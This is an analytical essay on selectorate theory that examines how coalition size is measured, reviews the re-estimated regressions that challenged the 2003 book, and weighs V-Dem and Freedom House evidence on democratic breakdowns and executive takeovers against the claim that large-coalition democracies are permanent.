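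Because the newer index takes thousands of distinct values, it can detect a gradual takeover that the older one would miss. But it may also record a shrinking coalition too early. A president who harasses opposition parties lowers W at once, even if she still needs as many votes as before to win. Including the treatment of the opposition in W also makes it hard to maintain the theorists' distinction between institutions and policies.

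The newer index doesn't count people either. A W of 0.5 means that a country's average score lies halfway between the two most extreme cases, and the score still doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. Researchers can look for a point on the scale beyond which regimes rarely change, but they can't check whether it is the theory's turning point because the scale doesn't correspond to a number of supporters.

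### Is a large coalition just another name for democracy?

Both indices consist largely of competitive elections, open access to office and free parties, which are what most people mean by democracy. The claim that regimes with large coalitions are stable may therefore only restate the finding that full democracies are stable, which many rival theories are also meant to explain.

Three of the older index's four points come from Polity scales that also go into Polity's democracy score. The party-system point is also a problem because Polity reserves the top score for countries where stable and enduring political groups regularly compete for national influence. A country with a W of 1 has therefore already shown some political stability, so it is less surprising to find that such countries tend to be stable afterwards.

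Moving to V-Dem did not remove the overlap. V-Dem (2026) includes the autonomy of the election authority in its clean elections index, and opposition autonomy and barriers to parties in its freedom of association index. Both indices are part of its main index of electoral democracy. The fourth component overlaps less, although V-Dem uses some of the same information about how leaders take office to judge whether a country's officials are elected.

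V-Dem also publishes a "uniqueness score" for each indicator, which is the proportion of its variation not shared with the other indicators in the same index. The score is 0.484 for the autonomy of the election authority, 0.285 for barriers to parties, and only 0.023 for the autonomy of opposition parties. Experts' ratings of opposition parties therefore add almost no information beyond their ratings of a country's other freedoms of association.

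The permanence claim is still an empirical one, since a country with a W of 1 today could have a W of 0.25 in ten years. But the result would be hard to explain. If high-W countries keep a high W, that could be because members of large coalitions gain nothing from a purge, or equally because courts, parties and voters defend democracy for reasons unconnected with the number of the leader's supporters.

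Comparing equally democratic countries whose coalitions differ in size, because of their electoral rules or bloc voting, could help decide between these explanations. But both indices leave out most of this variation.

### Seventy coefficients, re-estimated

The theorists saw that critics might dismiss W as a stand-in for democracy, so in the 2003 book they tried to show that W predicted how governments behave even after taking democracy into account. They used regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with one variable while others stay the same. One of their main conclusions was that W was a better predictor than democracy when the regression included both.

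Clarke and Stone objected to how the book controlled for democracy. W and democracy had a correlation of about 0.8, so they shared nearly two-thirds of their variation. An ordinary regression that includes both attributes this shared variation to neither. The theorists instead used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then controlled only for the residual, the part of the score that the prediction missed. Because the residual is uncorrelated with W, this method attributed all of the shared variation to W.

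Clarke and Stone prove that this procedure, called residualisation, gives W exactly the coefficient it would have if democracy were missing from the equation altogether. In the simplest case:

reported effect of W = actual effect of W + (rise in democracy that accompanies W × effect of democracy)

The book treated national income in the same way, which made a large difference to its estimate for savings. In the original regression, moving from the smallest to the largest coalition was estimated to raise savings by 12.64 percentage points. Democracy rises by 1.01 with W and has an effect of −7.74 on savings, while the logarithm of income rises by 3.69 and has an effect of 6.24. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives a bias of about 15.22, so the corrected effect of W is −2.58, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the bias came from income. Rich countries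 save more and tend to have large coalitions, so the effect of income on savings was counted as an effect of coalition size.

Government spending as a share of the economy is a more damaging example, because the theory firmly predicts that leaders with large coalitions have to spend more. The original coefficient was 2.32, in the predicted direction. After correction, it was −4.47 and statistically significant, so larger coalitions were associated with lower spending.

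Clarke and Stone repeated this for 70 coefficients from the book's two main empirical chapters. Twenty-eight were no longer significant, and five were significant with the opposite sign. The method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The book's estimate was that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy. Clarke and Stone found this to be more than four times too large, which leaves a gain of less than three and a half years.

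Of the 70 coefficients, 37 passed the re-estimation, though many of them shrank. The results for investment, trade, the number of doctors and immunity to measles were stronger than the book had reported. The theorists' most important results, by their own account, were those for economic growth, government spending and what they call core public goods, such as civil liberties and peace. Most of these collapsed or became much smaller.

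Clarke and Stone accepted that the theory might be correct and the measures flawed. To test this, they replaced the book's W/S with a measure from the political scientist G. Bingham Powell's work on elections. Ten results then significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were insignificant, and only two, for income and openness to trade, supported it.

### What the theorists conceded

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of residualisation but rejected the conclusion that coalition size fails to predict public and private goods. They ran new tests without residuals, controlling for the elements of democracy that W does not contain. W had the predicted sign and was statistically significant for 28 of 31 goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than those other elements did.

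Clarke and Stone tested whether W adds anything once the full democracy score is in the equation, while Morrow and colleagues tested whether the components of democracy that make up W matter more than the remaining components. Both results can be true. Since W includes competition for office and competition between parties, it would be surprising if the remaining components mattered more. The reply by Morrow and colleagues doesn't show that the number of supporters is why the components in W matter.

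Clarke and Stone were plainly right about the method, as the theorists conceded. The theorists had defended the method privately by arguing that democracy is itself a result of W. If so, it is reasonable to leave democracy out and estimate the total effect of W, including any part that works through democracy. But that estimate cannot support the book's repeated claim that W matters independently of democracy.

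The corrected regressions don't cleanly test the effect of coalition size either. When a regression includes both W and a democracy score that draws on the same Polity scales, the coefficient on W depends on what the score leaves out, mainly W's point for civilian rule and its arbitrary cutoffs. Clarke and Stone checked that the overlap did not make their estimates too imprecise, but even a precise estimate based on these remaining differences reveals little about how many people a leader needs. W remains a useful summary of several democratic institutions, but it is still unproven that coalition size causes their benefits.

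Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, reached a similar view of the exchange. They remained sceptical after the reply because of how the theorists measure W and S. They cite Hanson's earlier work on W and ethnic diversity, which found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W affects public goods beyond what ordinary measures of political rights and competition capture.

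Both sides were arguing about what governments provide. None of the 70 coefficients or the 31 goods measures whether a democracy lasts, so neither side's figures settle the permanence claim. The figures are still relevant to that claim, because it will be just as hard to distinguish coalition size from democracy in a test of permanence that uses the same index.

### How well do W and S describe autocracies?

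Coalition size is even harder to measure in dictatorships, because their written rules often reveal little about who keeps the ruler in power. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Gallagher and Hanson doubted the concepts of S and W and judged their measurement to be flawed. They argued that the flawed measurement casts doubt on the 2003 book's central findings about how long rulers survive, and concluded that the theory is "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

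Gallagher and Hanson's 2013 chapter gives the evidence from communist and East Asian countries. The theory implies that communist regimes should all resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite represses everyone else and does little for their welfare. China and Vietnam instead combined repression with fast growth and large reductions in poverty, as Taiwan and South Korea had done under capitalist dictatorships. Gallagher and Hanson also found nothing in the theory to explain why the Soviet Union collapsed while China, Vietnam and Cuba did not.

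They trace the failure to two assumptions. The model assumes that public goods come as a single bundle, so a ruler cannot build schools and roads while banning newspapers. It also assumes that every member of the selectorate has the same preferences, so only the size of the coalition matters. But if a small coalition consists of people who profit from exports, its leader may well promote growth. Even a perfectly accurate index of size would not capture this.

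Selectorate theorists could answer that their theory describes average tendencies, which a handful of successful autocracies doesn't overturn. Gallagher and Hanson anticipate this answer and point out that economic performance varies enormously among small-coalition regimes, which include both the best and the worst records. This variation is a good reason to doubt predictions about any particular dictatorship, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that large-coalition governments do reasonably well most of the time.

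### Testing the new index against its rivals

The 2022 index was partly a response to complaints about crude measurement. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) compared it with eight widely used measures of regime type to see which best accounted for 30 measures of what governments provide. They used the Akaike information criterion, which scores a statistical model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and the Vuong test, which checks whether one model's better fit could be due to chance. The new index generally did better than the other measures, both across all regimes and within democracies and non-democracies separately.

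The results within each group are the most interesting, because the index cannot outperform other measures there merely by separating democracies from dictatorships. They show that it captures politically important differences that some other measures miss. But it may fit better simply because its four V-Dem components are a good selection of democratic institutions. The tests compared whole indices, so they could not show whether the best-performing one works because it tracks the number of essential supporters.

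Expert ratings bring a further risk when they are used to measure both a cause and its supposed effect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Anticipating Instability* uses V-Dem as its main source for both institutions and the policies that those institutions are supposed to explain. Experts who think well of a country may rate both its elections and its public services generously, which would make the two look more closely connected than they are.

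The theorists also repeated their main analyses with Polity's democracy score in place of W. In *Anticipating Instability* they found few substantive differences and attributed those mainly to the smaller variation in Polity's score. Their 2022 article on institutional change also reports similar results with either measure. The findings therefore don't depend on the four particular V-Dem ratings used to code W. But if an ordinary democracy score produces the same findings, they are no evidence that coalition size is responsible.

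### Asking experts about supporters directly

Another approach is to ask experts how large a regime's support is instead of inferring it from institutions. Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Throne*, drew on about 1,000 country experts to cover roughly 2,000 regimes in almost 200 countries between 1789 and 2020. They define a support group as people who back the regime and whose withdrawal would substantially raise the chance that it loses power.

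Autocracies have smaller support coalitions than democracies on average, as selectorate theory predicts. But autocracies' coalitions vary considerably in size, and institutional differences explain only part of this variation. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that using institutions as a proxy for coalition size introduces "considerable measurement error". They also find that autocracies' support coalitions grew over the twentieth century, even where rulers never faced a competitive election. That growth could easily be missed by an index based on competitive elections.

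These estimates are closer to the idea of an essential supporter, but they concern a regime's supporters, whereas W concerns a leader's. In a dictatorship the two groups may be almost the same. In a democracy, a voter who detests the prime minister may still support the constitution and resist anyone who tries to overthrow it. That voter can belong to the regime's support coalition but not to the prime minister's winning coalition. The Political Settlements Dataset, which other researchers compiled at the same time, estimates the size of the bloc behind each leader. However, it covers only 42 countries of the Global South since 1946, so it leaves out the rich democracies for which the permanence claim looks most plausible.

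## How often have democracies broken down, and how?

If a large enough coalition makes democracy permanent, collapses should be rare or absent among democracies whose leaders depend on many people. Researchers have counted collapses, although nobody has counted the supporters a president or general needs. Testing the prediction requires deciding which countries were democracies and when they stopped being so, and researchers disagree about both.

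### Ninety breakdowns in two centuries

In *The hunt for stable democracy*, Svolik (2014) counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. In 55 of them, the armed or security forces removed an elected government, as in Chile in 1973. Another 27 were incumbent takeovers, which he calls executive takeovers. His examples include the takeovers by Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez. Of the other eight breakdowns, six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

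A total number of breakdowns means little without the number of democracies at risk and how long each had lasted. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik 2014), the article behind this count, uses a statistical model to look for a point in a democracy's life after which breakdowns become much rarer and stay rare. For coups, it finds such a point after about two decades, when the annual risk of breakdown falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. If those risks stayed constant, a new democracy would have a 46 percent chance of collapsing within 20 years, and an established one about a 10 percent chance. The article finds no such point for takeovers.

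Svolik's result for takeovers casts doubt on selectorate theory's claim that supporters will defend a large coalition against a leader's attempt to shrink it, but does not refute that claim. If supporters defended it well, old democracies should be at least as safe from their own leaders as from their generals. But Svolik measured the age of democracies, not the size of their coalitions, and an old democracy does not necessarily have a larger coalition than a young one.

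### What counts as a democracy?

Researchers draw the line between democracy and autocracy in several places. Bermeo (2016) counts a country as democratic if it scores 6 or higher on Polity's scale of −10 to 10. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, rates countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free, and Treisman (2021) notes that people have often equated "Free" with democratic. V-Dem requires free and fair multiparty elections for the executive, and satisfactory levels of suffrage, freedom of expression and freedom of association. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy records when countries first met particular conditions, such as holding competitive elections in which virtually all adults could vote.

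Treisman counts Freedom House's Partly Free countries as undemocratic because about two-thirds of their yearly observations are also classified as non-democracies in Polity. The two sources disagree on the remaining third or so. A researcher who counts every fall from Free to Partly Free as a breakdown will therefore find some breakdowns that do not appear in Polity.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) covers the last two decades on the stricter standard. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free through 2025 and 11 did not, a loss rate of about one in 150 per year. At Svolik's risk for new democracies, about 40 of the 87 would have collapsed in that time, and at his risk for established ones, about eight. The comparison is rough because a country can lose its Free rating without its democracy breaking down, but on this evidence countries with good scores have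 been fairly safe.

The number of breakdowns also depends on how breakdown is defined. V-Dem classifies every country each year, but when it tracks longer changes, it records a democratic breakdown only after a country has become an autocracy and held its first national election as one. Zambia became an autocracy again in the yearly classification in 2025, but V-Dem still lists it as having recovered from an earlier breakdown.

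### From soldiers to elected leaders

According to Svolik, coups were the main way democracies broke down during the Cold War. They became rarer afterwards. Bermeo measures their frequency as the number of coups per 100 democracies in each five-year period. V-Dem counts 36 democracies in 1975 and 87 in 2025, so four coups would be a rate of 11 using the 1975 count and less than 5 using the 2025 count. A falling rate can therefore reflect a growing number of democracies as well as fewer coups.

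Sudden takeovers by elected leaders also declined. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution to seize more power in one move. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* lists five during the 1990s, in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Leaders who wanted to avoid being held accountable by voters increasingly did so in small steps, many of them legal.

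V-Dem's latest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026), describes the ten largest declines in democracy now under way in countries that had been stable beforehand, and the ten largest in countries that had recently become more democratic. Eleven of these twenty countries were democracies that have since broken down. The table sorts these eleven breakdowns by route, using V-Dem's descriptions, and compares them with Svolik's count to show how far the mix of routes has shifted.

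| Route | Svolik, 1789–2008 | Largest declines under way in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 55 (61%) | 2 (18%) |
| Takeover by elected leaders | 27 (30%) | 8 (73%) |
| Civil war or uprising | 8 (9%) | 1 (9%) |
| Total | 90 | 11 |

The eight takeovers were in El Salvador, Georgia, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nicaragua and Serbia. Soldiers seized power in Burkina Faso and Niger, and Libya's brief democracy ended in civil war.

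The 73 percent figure is only a rough estimate of the new share, because it rests on eleven cases and leaves out declines that have already ended, such as the one that followed Thailand's 2014 coup. V-Dem is also unsure whether Mexico and Indonesia are still democracies, since both are close to its cutoff. Without those two, elected leaders account for six of nine breakdowns, which is still a majority.

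Coups have become more common again. Soldiers ousted the elected government of Madagascar in 2025, and in Guinea-Bissau armed men stormed the election commission and destroyed ballots. Freedom House counts nine African countries that have had a coup since 2019. Some of the overthrown rulers were autocrats, as in Sudan and Gabon, so not every coup ended a democracy.

The two routes also differ in speed. After Mali's coup in 2012, Freedom House moved the country from Free to Not Free in a single year, skipping the middle category. Takeovers by elected leaders have typically taken about a decade to do comparable damage, according to Nord and colleagues. Under selectorate theory, a slow takeover should be easier to stop, because supporters have years to notice that the leader needs them less. A theorist could answer that each step is too small to justify the risk of opposing the leader. In the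 worked case, for example, the favourites lost only 0.6 percent from a small purge.

### The position in 2026

V-Dem and Freedom House both published reports in March 2026 that cover events to the end of 2025. They agree on the direction of change but not on its size.

| | V-Dem | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, or countries rated Free | 87 of 179 | 45% of countries |
| Earlier level | 95 in 2016 | 46% in 2005 |
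| Countries declining | 44 | 54 |
| Countries improving | 18 | 35 |

The last two rows measure decline differently. Freedom House compares each country's score with the previous year's and counts a drop of even one point on its 100-point scale. V-Dem adds up changes over several years and lists a country only when its electoral democracy score has moved by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 44 of V-Dem's declining countries have therefore declined substantially, while many of Freedom House's 54 may have changed very little.

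V-Dem's total of 87 democracies is also uncertain. Nord and colleagues place 13 of them in a "grey zone" because they might be autocracies, and another eight countries classed as autocracies might be democracies, so the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The total has fallen by eight since its peak in 2016, which is less than the 13 democracies whose status is in doubt.

The quality of democracy has declined more clearly than the number of democracies. V-Dem distinguishes liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures constrain the executive and the law protects civil liberties, from electoral democracies, which meet only the basic standard. Between 2009 and 2025, the number of liberal democracies fell from 45 to 31, while electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56, so the combined total dropped by only four. Most of the decline was therefore backsliding within democracies rather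 than breakdown.

For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not classify the United States as a liberal democracy, although the decline has so far had little effect on US elections. Freedom House lowered the country's score by three points to 81 but still rates it Free.

Figures weighted by population look much worse. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 21 percent of people live in Free countries, down from 46 percent two decades earlier. Much of that fall comes from India's downgrade to Partly Free in 2020. India has almost 1.5 billion people, about 18 percent of the world's population, so the share would be about 39 percent if Freedom House still rated it Free. V-Dem's equivalent figure fell from 50 to 26 percent over the same two decades, and V-Dem now counts India as an autocracy.

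Counting each country equally tests the permanence claim better than weighting by population, because the theory is about what keeps regimes stable, and each regime is one case however many people live under it. Weighting by population makes sense for measuring how many people enjoy political freedom.

Of the 44 countries in decline, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have broken down. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to collapse than to survive. That conclusion applies only to declines large enough to meet V-Dem's threshold, and it leaves out countries that are already recovering. Including the nine recovering countries that were democracies when their decline began gives 19 breakdowns among 37, or about half. Some of the 13 declining democracies that have survived so far may still break down, since eight of them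 joined the list only this year or last.

### Is the world really backsliding?

V-Dem and Freedom House both depend on judgement, and experts could have become harsher over time even if the countries they rate had not changed. Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at indicators that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. They accepted that democracy had deteriorated in particular countries but doubted the worldwide trend, which might partly reflect experts' growing pessimism after years of alarming news.

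V-Dem researchers replied that these indicators cover only a narrow part of democracy, and that they found little evidence of experts becoming harsher. The first point is persuasive for recent cases. According to Nord and colleagues, the American legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025 while the electoral parts of democracy held steady, so an indicator based on who wins elections would have missed the decline. Freedom House likewise finds that media freedom, personal expression and due process have declined most since 2005, and none of these losses shows up in election results.

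V-Dem's statistical safeguards do not fully answer the objection. V-Dem reports a confidence interval for each score and treats a change in an indicator as significant only if the intervals do not overlap. This guards against random disagreement among experts. But if all the experts became more pessimistic, their scores would fall while their disagreements stayed the same, so the intervals would not widen to reflect the shared bias.

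The two sides are also closer than they seem when each country counts equally, regardless of population. V-Dem's average score per country has fallen by 10 percent since 2012, while its population-weighted average has fallen by 30 percent since 2003. The share of countries that Freedom House rates Free has hardly changed in twenty years. A decline this modest could be hard to detect from election results alone.

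According to the analysis site Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, the founding director of the V-Dem Institute, argues that more countries are becoming autocratic at once than in the 1930s. But he also observes that the process is much slower than in the twentieth century and usually less violent.

For the question of permanence, the dispute matters most for countries near the line between democracy and autocracy. It is obvious when soldiers have arrested the president, but deciding when an elected leader has made elections unfair takes judgement. A small shift in experts' standards could move a country such as Mexico or Indonesia across that line. Counts of breakdowns therefore become less certain as takeovers by elected leaders replace coups.

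### How many recoveries last?

Marina Nord and four colleagues named declines that reverse "U-turns" in *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), which catalogues them since 1900. A U-turn is a substantial decline followed by a substantial improvement within five years of the decline's end. Treating the decline and the recovery as one event lets researchers study whether a democracy under attack recovers.

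V-Dem's 2026 report lists ten U-turns in progress and three that have recently ended. By the end of 2025, the thirteen countries had fared as follows:

- Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland turned around before democracy broke down, and remain democracies.
- Bolivia and Mauritius broke down but restored democracy.
- Zambia, Ecuador, the Maldives and Tunisia improved and then declined again.
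- Thailand improved substantially and Benin slightly, but both remain autocracies.

Seven of the thirteen recoveries have therefore produced or preserved a democracy that survives today. Five of those seven began in 2022 or later, too recently to call them lasting. Poland's score also remains below its 2015 level, and Nord and colleagues note that the new government has had difficulty undoing some of its predecessor's changes.

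Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that such recoveries are weak evidence of resilience if the country soon declines again. In Zambia, for example, voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021, and V-Dem classified the country as a democracy again by 2022. But the change of leader did not remove the incentive to weaken the rules, and the new government then began restricting the media and free speech itself.

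Several U-turns also raise doubts about whether democracy had broken down in the first place. V-Dem classified Mauritius as an autocracy in 2023, but its government lost an election in 2024 and left office. Zambia's government did the same in 2021, after V-Dem had classified the country as an autocracy for most of a decade. If breakdown means that the government can no longer lose an election, neither country had quite reached it. In selectorate terms, their leaders still depended on many voters, whatever they had done to the press and the opposition.

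Voters ended most of the declines that stopped before breakdown. In Brazil, Poland, Botswana and Guatemala, the decline reversed when the governing side lost an election. This broadly fits what selectorate theorists argue, since a leader with a large coalition can lose office when a modest number of supporters leave. But their argument requires supporters to leave because the leader threatens their places in the coalition, and election results don't show whether voters were defending those places, punishing corruption or worrying about prices.

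### Where breakdowns cluster

Countries between democracy and autocracy are the least stable. Freedom House reports that 87 percent of the countries it rated Free in 2005 stayed Free, and 71 percent of those rated Not Free stayed Not Free. Fewer than half of the Partly Free countries kept their rating. Nineteen fell to Not Free, while nine rose to Free and are still rated Free.

This pattern resembles the dangerous middle in the 2008 model, but it would appear under almost any theory. A democracy that an elected leader is dismantling has to pass through the middle of the scale before it breaks down, so some Partly Free countries were probably already collapsing when Freedom House rated them. Instability may therefore cause a middling score, instead of resulting from it.

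Breakdowns are also common in countries that only recently became democratic. Of the 28 democracies in V-Dem's current list of declines, 14 declined soon after democratising, and ten of those have broken down. The other 14 had been stable beforehand, and five of them have broken down. Long stability reduces the danger, but five in 14 is still high once a serious decline has begun.

Svolik found that coups are most likely in former military dictatorships, and takeovers in new democracies that have rich natural resources or a presidential constitution. Both are more common in poor or stagnant economies. A coup also makes another more likely by damaging the institutions that might prevent it. Thailand has had more than 20 coups and attempted coups since the 1930s, and Mali, where a coup ended democracy in 2012, has had two more since.

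Most of these cases are consistent with selectorate theory. Oil income makes a leader less dependent on citizens, and a new democracy may have a coalition that is large on paper but small in practice. Countries that had scored as full democracies are harder to reconcile with the theory. Eleven of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free lost that rating after 2005, though not all of them ceased to be democracies. By V-Dem's stricter standard, at least two of the recent breakdowns, those in Hungary and Serbia, began in liberal democracies.

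Hungary is the harder of the two to explain. In 2005, Freedom House gave it 93 points out of 100, the same score as the United States. By 2025 it had 65, and V-Dem had classified it as an autocracy since 2018. Selectorate theorists can argue that Hungary's winning coalition was never large enough, but they would need a measure that showed this before 2010, while nearly all the institutions their indices score were still working well.

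## Do regimes with larger coalitions change less?

A single poorly fitting case like Hungary doesn't necessarily refute a theory about average tendencies. In their 2022 article on institutional change, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked for the general pattern in 162 countries over 7,269 country-years (one country in one year). They measured coalition size with W, their 0-to-1 index based on V-Dem data, and studied how far and in which direction it changed.

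Their theory predicts that leaders will head off most threats in advance, so the two theorists first estimated how much danger each leader was in and then compared those estimates with later changes in winning coalition size (W).

### Estimating a leader's danger

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated the chance of a coup (including failed attempts), a revolution and a change of leader in each country-year. Their predictors were coalition size (W), recent protest, income, economic growth and population, along with the leader's age, health and time in office. They classed a leader as sick if the leader died of a chronic disease within the next five years.

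The risks of a coup and of a revolution were highest in regimes with mid-sized coalitions. For leaders who have ruled for several years, however, the risk of losing office keeps rising with coalition size (W). According to the published coefficients, a new and healthy leader who faces an average level of protest is most at risk of a coup when W is about 0.47. The yearly risk there is 11 percentage points higher than at W = 0 and 14 points higher than at W = 1. The risk of revolution peaks at W = 0.43, where it is 20 points higher than at W = 0 and 35 points higher than at W = 1. The statistical model allows the curve to bend only once, so the exact position of each peak means little.

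A leader's illness also matters most when the coalition is of intermediate size. At W = 0.5, a dying leader's risk of a coup is about 6 percentage points higher than a healthy leader's, and the risk of a revolution is about 5 points higher. Economic growth has a smaller effect. An extra percentage point lowers the risk of a coup by a quarter of a point.

These estimates predict individual coups and revolutions badly. They explain less than 10 percent of the variation, leaving aside fixed differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, because a leader who can see a coup coming will usually act to prevent it. But the poor fit is not evidence for their explanation, because a model that lacked important causes of coups would predict just as badly. Their model does leave out several known causes, because the data cover too few countries.

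### How far W moves in three years

In the second stage, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared each country's W one year before the estimated threat with its W two years after it. They modelled both the average change and the variance, which measures how widely the changes scatter around that average. For a country whose leader neither loses office nor is at any estimated risk of losing it, their result is

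variance = exp(−6.079 + 7.416 × W − 10.91 × W²)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Variance is in squared units. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it gives the size of a typical movement on the 0–1 scale. The table applies the formula at six coalition sizes.

| Coalition size (W) | Variance | Typical movement over three years |
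|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0023 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.0065 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.0078 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.0039 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The article rounds the variance of changes in coalition size (W) to 0.01 when W is 0.4 and 0.001 when W is 0.8, so the typical change is about three times as large at 0.4. W changes most when it is about 0.34, so mid-sized coalitions are the least stable, as the theory predicts. The smallest coalitions are more stable than the mid-sized ones but much less stable than the largest.

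The hypothetical president who filled the election authority with loyalists cut W from 0.83 to 0.69. That fall of 0.14 is about one and a half times the typical change at W = 0.4, but five times that at W = 0.8.

Regimes that score high on this index change less, and the scale's upper limit can't explain the whole difference. The limit must matter very close to 1, where a country has little room to rise. But W typically moves by 0.08 in a regime at 0.2 and by 0.03 in a regime at 0.8, even though the first is as far from the bottom of the scale as the second is from the top.

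Coalition size (W) may not be the reason that regimes with larger coalitions change less. The variance equation includes W and the risk and occurrence of leader change, but not national income, so the estimated effect of W may include some of the stability of rich countries.

Danger to the leader has its largest effect when the coalition is mid-sized. In a fuller version of the model, raising the estimated risk of losing office from zero to 20 percent roughly quadruples the variance at W = 0.4 but raises it by only about half at W = 0.8. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that leaders in mid-sized regimes respond to threats by changing institutions, while leaders with large coalitions mostly leave them unchanged.

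They also argue that the fear of losing office unsettles institutions more than an actual change of leader does, citing the larger coefficient on risk. But that coefficient describes a jump from no risk of losing office to certainty of losing it, which leaders hardly ever experience. In the simpler version of the model, the estimated risk has to rise by about 24 percentage points to add as much variance as an actual change of leader. Both effects are substantial, and the comparison doesn't clearly show which matters more.

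Bueno de Mesquita and Smith then separated the 5,108 country-years in which the leader stayed from the 2,161 in which the leader fell that year or the next. A high estimated risk went with much larger changes in W when leaders stayed, but made little difference when they fell. They suggest that the leaders who fell had failed to respond. That is possible, but the three-year window in those cases also includes the successor's actions, so the comparison can't show that the fallen leader did nothing.

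### Protesters, plotters and the direction of change

On average, the estimates fit the theory's prediction that leaders enlarge the coalition when they fear the public and shrink it when they fear insiders. The table shows how W changes over three years when the estimated risk of a coup or a revolution is ten percentage points higher, based on the coefficients from the fuller model.

| Coalition size (W) | Coup risk ten points higher | Revolution risk ten points higher |
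|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.020 | +0.012 |
| 0.4 | −0.041 | +0.010 |
| 0.6 | −0.036 | +0.005 |
| 0.8 | −0.007 | −0.005 |

Both responses almost vanish in large-coalition regimes and are modest even in mid-sized ones. A ten-point rise in coup risk, nearly the whole gap between the smallest and mid-sized coalitions, lowers W by only 0.04, less than half of a typical change. A leader's danger therefore predicts whether institutions will change better than it predicts the direction of change. When both risks are high, their effects partly cancel out.

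The results for actual coups are less clear. A coup lowers W by about 5 percent of the scale in the simpler version of the model, but has no average effect in the fuller version.

The simpler version estimates a single effect of a coup for every regime, while the fuller one lets the effect vary with W and also controls for growth, income and population. In the fuller version, the estimated effect is +0.05 where W is 0, almost nothing where W is 0.4, and −0.09 where W is 0.8. These figures are only suggestive, since none of the three terms behind them is statistically significant. The pattern makes sense, though, because soldiers who overthrow an elected government usually end up needing fewer supporters, while those who overthrow a king or a tyrant may need more.

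The single estimate may also give too much weight to coups against governments with large coalitions. This kind of regression gives more weight to changes where the predicted scatter is small, and the predicted scatter is very small at W = 0.8. The coup variable also combines failed and successful attempts, so neither version measures how much a successful coup harms a democracy.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that estimated risks predict institutional change at least as well as actual events do. By the Akaike criterion, the fuller model does fit better with risks than with events, but the simpler model fits better with events. Each model fits better still when it includes both. The fuller model fits much better overall, which is a reason to prefer its result.

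Leaders try to prevent the threats they foresee, so an unforeseeable shock makes a cleaner test. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used earthquakes as that shock in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. A serious earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the regimes with the smallest coalitions and had no such effect in those with large ones. They also found that where W was already large, growing protest did little to change it over three years. The study is good evidence that citizens of large-coalition regimes are harder to provoke into mass protest, but weaker evidence that their institutions resist change, because it measured institutions with the older and coarser five-point index.

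### Does a steady index mean permanent democracy?

The 2022 article's review of earlier research includes the claim that democracy becomes permanent beyond some coalition size, but this is not one of the seven hypotheses that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith set out to test. They find that coalition size (W) changes less when it is large. Concluding from this that democracy becomes permanent would take several further steps.

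The study measures changes in an index and does not record whether a democracy broke down. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 may end a country's last competitive elections, but it counts the same as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, which may leave a country fully democratic. Slow takeovers are especially easy to miss. If an elected leader reduced W from 0.8 to 0.5 over nine years, each three-year change would be about 0.1, barely more than is routine for a regime with a mid-sized coalition. The data would not show when voters lost the power to remove her.

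Low variance is also compatible with occasional collapse. Suppose 1,000 three-year periods all begin at W = 0.8, and W stays there in 998 of them but falls to 0.2 in the other two. The variance would be about 0.0007, slightly less than the estimate in the table, even though two democracies had collapsed. Variance measures the usual size of changes, so a low variance does not show that the rarest and largest changes never happen, as the permanence claim requires.

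The variances in the table are for regimes in which no leader lost office or was expected to, so they don't cover successful coups, which remove the leader. If the leader of a regime at W = 0.8 had an estimated 30 percent risk of losing office and did lose it, the simpler model would put the typical movement at 0.06 instead of 0.03. In the fuller model, a change of leader adds little volatility to large-coalition regimes, presumably because most such changes follow ordinary elections. But an average over ordinary elections is weak evidence about the rare cases in which soldiers or a defeated president ignore the result.

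W also tends to fall from high values and rise from low ones. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute this to the ends of the scale, since a country at the top can only go down. But their model also compares each country with its own average. By that measure, a country whose W is 0.1 above its usual level can expect to lose about 0.02 of that gain within three years. If crossing a threshold made democracy permanent, countries that crossed it should keep their gains. The drift doesn't rule out such a threshold, because random errors in expert ratings would also make unusually high scores fall back, but the study offers no evidence of one.

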